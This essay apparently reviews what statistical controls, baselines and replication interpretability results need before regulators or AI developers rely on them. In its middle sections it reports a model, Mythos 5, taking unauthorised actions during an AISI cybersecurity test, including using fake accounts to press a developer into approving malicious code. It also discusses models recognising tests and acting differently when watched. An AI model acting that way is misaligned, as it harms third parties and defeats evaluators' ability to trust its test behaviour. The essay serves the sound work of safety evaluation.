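The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep technical documentation. Mahale quotes the relevant passages as amended in 2026. Annex IV asks providers to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures people need to interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. They request the explanation from the organisation that used the system, which may depend on the provider for the answer.

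None of these passages mentions circuits or features, and a provider could describe a system's general logic in terms of its design, training data and inputs. But a general description fits every decision the system makes, so it can't explain why the system rejected one applicant and accepted another. A circuit seems to offer a more specific explanation, so providers might want to file one.

Mahale proposes a rule for when they should. A claim is fit to file if

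p ≥ 1 − α,

where p is the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common claim and α is the amount of disagreement a regulator will tolerate. If the regulator tolerates 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. In his experiment on GPT-2 small, he tested statements for people who oversee a system and for people affected by it, and none passed.

If a circuit in a provider's Annex IV documentation failed to replicate, the provider could replace it with other evidence about the system. A rejected applicant would be in a worse position, because they might challenge the decision using an explanation that another competent analyst would contradict.

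### Decisions that a failed replication would change

Most of Anthropic's published decisions would probably have been the same without the steering results. The company set the level of safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 by testing the model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, whether the model recognizes tests is one part of an argument that also draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the model's unreliability on complex tasks.

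By autumn 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to anything found inside a model. Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and developers will depend more on evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

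Outsiders also can't easily tell how much any single result counted toward a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a new model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks the decisions are usually good. If a company does not say in advance what result would change its decision, outsiders can't know how a failed replication would have affected it.

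The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the test. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help settle the dispute.

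The improvement should carry over to real use if training caused it, which would strengthen the case for placing fewer restrictions on the newer models, but it could disappear if the models are recognising the test. If Anthropic suppressed test recognition and the newer models still behaved well, that would favour training as the explanation, provided the steering had removed the recognition. But if AISI then repeated the experiment with its own vectors and the unauthorised actions returned, the case for fewer restrictions would be much weaker.

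## What evidence, baselines and reporting to require

If Anthropic and AISI both ran that experiment and got opposite results, nobody could tell which to believe without knowing how each team chose its vectors, how many it tried and what effect random vectors had. Papers often leave some of this out. Several groups have proposed rules for what researchers should test and report, but each rule catches only some mistakes.

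### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues begin with the wording of claims, and use refusal to illustrate their three levels of evidence. If a probe can predict from the activations at one layer whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that they can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If they change the activations and the model refuses more often, they can say that intervening there changes refusal on the prompts they tested. They still can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or assume that the intervention will stop new jailbreaks. The highest level concerns single cases, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

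Their checklist has seven items for authors to fill in:

1. what they measured
2. the level of evidence their method provides
3. the level their claim needs
4. whether the evidence reaches that level (if not, they add experiments or weaken the claim)
5. which other explanations they have not ruled out
6. what they varied to test the result, such as prompt templates, random seeds or kinds of ablation
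7. which models, prompts and tasks the result covers, and where it stops.

Items 3 and 4 depend on how people read verbs, which is a weak point. Before their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues decided that agreement among the language models grading the claims should exceed 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models reached 0.66 on the level of the methods but 0.56 on the level of the claims. Joshi and colleagues also classify "encodes" inconsistently. In the checklist, the claim that X encodes Y needs only correlational evidence, so a probe is enough. The pilot study placed the same claim at the highest level, so an author could follow the checklist and still count as overclaiming.

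The last three items are more useful because authors fill them in with facts. If researchers report that they tested a steering vector only on single questions in English, an engineer knows not to rely on it in long conversations or in French.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to give more detail on what could be wrong with their causal claims. An identification assumption is something that must be true for an experiment to support such a claim. Lin and Liu list three for experiments that swap activations between prompts to find a circuit: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, the swap does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. The small network of Makelov and colleagues violates the second assumption, because an edit sent information through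 a normally inactive component.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper's abstract state whether the paper makes a causal claim and which strategy supports it. The main text would number the assumptions, give reasons to believe each one, and discuss what changes if it fails. They take the idea from economics, where researchers still argue about causes but expect each other to state the assumptions behind a causal claim.

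With a list of a paper's assumptions, readers would know what to revisit when new evidence arrives. Work on SAEs often assumes that the dictionary contains the model's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If earlier papers had listed this assumption, readers could have seen which of the papers' conclusions the finding weakened.

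For each core assumption, the proposal lets authors run a test, show how the conclusions would change without the assumption, or state what finding would count against it. They could therefore comply without any new experiment, which is acceptable for a research paper but not for a safeguard. The proposal also exempts papers that avoid causal language, but an engineer who deploys a steering vector relies on the causal claim regardless of how the paper worded it.

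Lin and Liu's evidence that papers lack these lists is also weak. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but the people coding the papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely mention such a section. A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers also found no such section, though six papers discussed some assumptions. One person did the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu are right that their argument does not depend on how common the problem is, since a causal claim needs its assumptions either way.

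### Testing an explanation against chance

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll. It comes from a limited sample, so it has a margin of error. Researchers should also check whether the same method would have produced it from a system with nothing to find. To do this, they run the method on the trained model and on B copies with random weights, then calculate

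p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third kind predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. For this test, the random networks kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the later layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's last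 layers did significantly better, so the model had learned to represent location beyond what was in the token vectors, although these already contained much of the information.

The test measures what was added by training the later layers. A layer that fails it may still contain information, because much of what a probe detects is already in the words.

A network with random weights is a suitable baseline for probes but not for steering, because it writes gibberish with or without a steering vector. The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same length as the steering vector. This control can be too easy to beat. Shih and colleagues found that in Qwen, a vector for a different task also beat it.

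An explanation can beat chance without being the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues describe a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Researchers can tell them apart by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. If the output were dangerous and a safety team had found only A, switching A off would not prevent the output, because B would still produce it.

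### Selection and sample size

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 SAE features on 50 prompts, looking for one that makes a model choose the safer of two answers. None of them works, and each only disturbs the model so that it picks the safer answer with 50% probability. A rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the highest of 1,000 such rates is usually about 3.2 standard errors above the average. The best feature will therefore seem to work about 73% of the time. If the researcher had tested only that feature, the probability of getting such a good result by chance would have been roughly 0.1%. On new prompts, its success rate will fall to 50%. Searching a dictionary of 16,384 features would raise the apparent rate to about 77%.

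Choosing the feature on one set of prompts and scoring it on another avoids this problem. A single random direction is not an adequate control because it would score about 50%, making the useless feature look impressive. A fair control would be the best of 1,000 random directions, selected in the same way as the feature, which would also score about 73%. The same problem arises when researchers choose a layer, a strength or a prompt template by its results, as Morise did with steering strengths.

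New prompts help only if there are enough of them. Suppose researchers want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% significance level. To tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts in each arm of the experiment, that is, with steering and without it. For 60% and 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 prompts per arm. With 50 per arm, they would detect the difference only about one time in six. Using the same prompts in both arms usually reduces the number needed, because researchers can then compare the two answers to each prompt directly.

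Small differences between low rates take far more scenarios to detect. In Anthropic's honeypots, the steered Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions 9% of the time and the older Sonnet 4 did so 11% of the time. Telling those rates apart would take about 3,500 scenarios per model. Even if a model never misbehaves in n tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of misbehavior is about 3/n, so a clean result on 100 scenarios is compatible with misbehavior in about 3% of similar ones.

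### Agreement between analysts and later corrections

Researchers still have choices to make after fixing their controls and sample sizes, so Mahale requires at least a fraction 1 − α of the defensible analyses to agree on a claim about a circuit. The person filing the claim must list every setting a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. They must also report how many analyses agree and how many produced no circuit. A regulator using the rule does not have to decide which analysis is right.

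Analysts can agree on a claim even when it is uninformative. In Mahale's experiment, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections involved every component of the model, so they all led to the same claim and would pass his rule with 100% agreement. Vaguer claims also come closer to passing. When there were nine possible claims, the most common covered 41% of the analyses. A simpler statement for people affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and the more common one covered 73%. With two versions, though, one of them always covers at least half. The rule should also require that random circuits of the same size produce less agreement. Mahale made this comparison in his study but did not include it in the rule.

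Some problems emerge only after publication. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for what they call continuous collaborative reviewing, where researchers would get public credit for posting reruns, negative results and corrections too small for a paper. They would also debate guidelines on pages that anyone can propose changes to. Other tools would link each claim to the results it depends on and warn people following the claim when one of those results turns out to be wrong.

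Such warnings would be useful. Someone who reads only the original DoLa paper, for example, will not know about the scoring error that Da Silva and colleagues found. Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who retested the name circuit in GPT-2 with another method, recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and reported this in a comment under a blog post.

Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, including MIAME, a biology standard for the minimum information to report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, and GRADE, a system doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. The platform's main weakness is that it has no users yet. It would depend on unpaid work by people who already have little time for replication, whereas entrants to the BlackboxNLP challenge can at least hope for a publication. The proposal to calculate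 a probability for each claim is also risky, because a number based on guesses can easily look more precise than it is, even though Lan and colleagues describe these numbers as suggestions.

### Side effects and other models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) offers the most detailed set of tests. It recommends comparing each method with random directions, single neurons and, where labels exist, probes. It also says that researchers who ablate a component should ablate random components of the same total size for comparison. Finally, it recommends repeating the analysis with different seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts, and checking whether people who see the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't.

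For side effects, they define

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on all behaviours tested.

If steering changes the target by 0.40 and each of two other behaviours by 0.05, specificity is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. Testing six more behaviours that also change by 0.05 would lower it to 50%, although the intervention is the same. Two teams can compare their scores only if they test the same behaviours.

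A more serious problem is that each effect is an average over prompts. An intervention that fixes some arithmetic answers and spoils as many others would appear to have no effect. Tan and colleagues found such opposite effects on individual questions. Researchers should therefore report gains and losses separately. They should also report the worst result for any one subject, since RMU lowered the average MMLU score only slightly while the virology score collapsed.

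The number of models to test depends on which findings researchers expect to generalise. Trott (2025) examined attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. In every size, these heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions in the model varied more between runs, and especially between sizes. The claim that a model of this kind will develop such a head therefore generalises better than a claim about where the head will be.

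Researchers who target a component by its position may have to find it again in each new model, including a retrained version of the same model. Trott's comparison was also a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the models had the same training data and similar designs. He measured the heads' attention patterns, not the effect of ablating them. A test of an intervention should include several training runs, where these exist, as well as models from different developers.

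### A graded standard

The evidence researchers need to provide should depend on how others will use the result, so requiring all of this of every paper would be unreasonable.

An exploratory finding only suggests what to study next. A tested effect is a claim that an intervention changes one model's behaviour, and a general method is one that others can expect to work on their own models. Safety evidence is a result that a developer cites as a reason to release a model or relax another safeguard. Each level must also meet the requirements of the one before it.

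| | Exploratory finding | Tested effect | General method | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | None | A tuned prompt; a probe if the task is detection | Fine-tuning as well, with equal data and tuning for every method | The best safeguard already available, under the same attacks |
| Random controls | One, as a quick check | At least 20 of matched size, selected in the same way | Vectors or features for other behaviours too | The same controls on the model in use |
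| Held-out prompts | None, but report how many options were tried | About 400 per arm to detect a 10-point difference | New topics, formats and languages | Realistic use and new attacks; about 3,000 clean tests to support a rate below 0.1% |
| Models and seeds | One model | One model, three seeds | Five models from three families, five seeds | The exact model in use, again after each update |
| Side-effect tests | Note any that appear | Fluency and general ability | Results by subject, with gains and losses separate | Limits set in advance, including refusals of harmless requests |
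| Code | Prompts and settings | Full code and outputs | Code that an outsider has rerun | The same, privately to evaluators if necessary |
| Independent replication | None | None | One team with its own code and data | One team with access to the model in use |

Some of these numbers follow from the calculations above. Twenty random controls are the fewest that can give a p-value below 5%, and 3,000 clean tests put the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.1%. The numbers of models and seeds are judgments, and others could reasonably choose differently. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds of this kind may lack a theoretical basis. The seeds cover whatever is random in the method, such as SAE training or the sample of prompts, because retraining a large language model five times to test a steering vector is impractical.

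Researchers should tune the prompt baseline as carefully as the intervention. If they try 17 steering strengths, they should try about 17 prompts, and whoever writes the prompts should know how the judge defines success. Safety evidence for unlearning must also include attempts to recover the removed knowledge, at least by further training the model on unrelated text and on some of the removed facts. Developers of a monitor that only flags requests don't need to make a causal claim, but they must test the monitor on unfamiliar wording and compare it with an ordinary probe.

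Jalal-Kamali's ablation of the clarifying-question direction comes close to the level of a tested effect. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a drop as large as the one reported, from 23 to 5 of 50 requests. The ablation would still need more than one random direction, a tuned prompt for comparison and a check on general ability. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 falls short of safety evidence because the most effective vector had no matched control and no outside team repeated the experiment. Anthropic reasonably published the result as one piece of evidence among several, but it would not have justified relaxing a safeguard.

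Lee and colleagues argue that developers should also be able to use interpretability to predict failures before anyone observes them. At the highest level, a developer could record in advance which prompts it expects to make the intervention fail and what result would change the release decision.

### Objections and replies

Several of the most useful controls take little compute or money. Méloux and colleagues note that shuffling labels or rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one run of the model, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling saved activations. Joshi and colleagues spent about $139 in total to have eight language models grade their claims. Barez and colleagues accept that running all their tests could be too expensive for large studies, and the human experiments are also slow. But the expensive requirements, such as independent replication, apply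 only when somebody wants to rely on the result, and a developer with the money to train a frontier model can also pay for a few thousand test prompts.

At the lowest level of the graded standard, researchers need to do little more than label a finding as exploratory and say how many things they tried, which should ease some researchers' worry that rules will slow exploration. Joshi and colleagues also say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work. The greater danger is that other people will cite the work without the label. Anyone who cites an exploratory result as support for a safeguard should have to show that the result meets the higher level.

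It may also be too early to standardise. The field has adopted tests that turned out to be poor, such as the two SAEBench measures that Chanin wants researchers to abandon. If a regulator had required those scores, developers would have spent money improving poor measures of their SAEs. That is a good reason not to mandate particular metrics, but random controls and held-out prompts are useful with any metric. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and advise against trusting an auditing system until people have tested it in practice. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill in their lists of assumptions with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

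Psychology offers some evidence on whether such reforms work. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies and found a statistically significant effect in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. Méloux and colleagues recount that the reforms in psychology and the social sciences included larger samples, corrections for multiple tests and plans registered in advance. Some journals also began offering registered reports, which they accept before the authors know the results.

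Registered reports seem to have made negative results much easier to publish. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of the gap may be because researchers choose the format for claims they already doubt.

It is harder to show that the reforms made new findings more reliable. *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported a high replication rate for new studies that used these practices, but the journal retracted it in 2024, partly because its authors had wrongly described key analyses as preregistered. A registered plan helps only if someone compares it with the finished paper. Checking should be easier in interpretability, where a second team can often rerun the analysis on the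 same open model without recruiting participants.

Outsiders can't do any of this when the model is closed. Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since activations and steering tools could help someone remove a model's safeguards. One solution is to let a few evaluators work inside the company, as Apollo Research proposes. In a weaker alternative, outsiders choose the prompts, random controls and criteria for success, and the developer runs the experiment and returns every output. The outsiders would have to trust that the developer ran it as agreed, but the developer could no longer pick the test that gave the best result. A developer that refuses both can still use the intervention as an extra precaution, but it should not relax any other safeguard because the intervention is in place.
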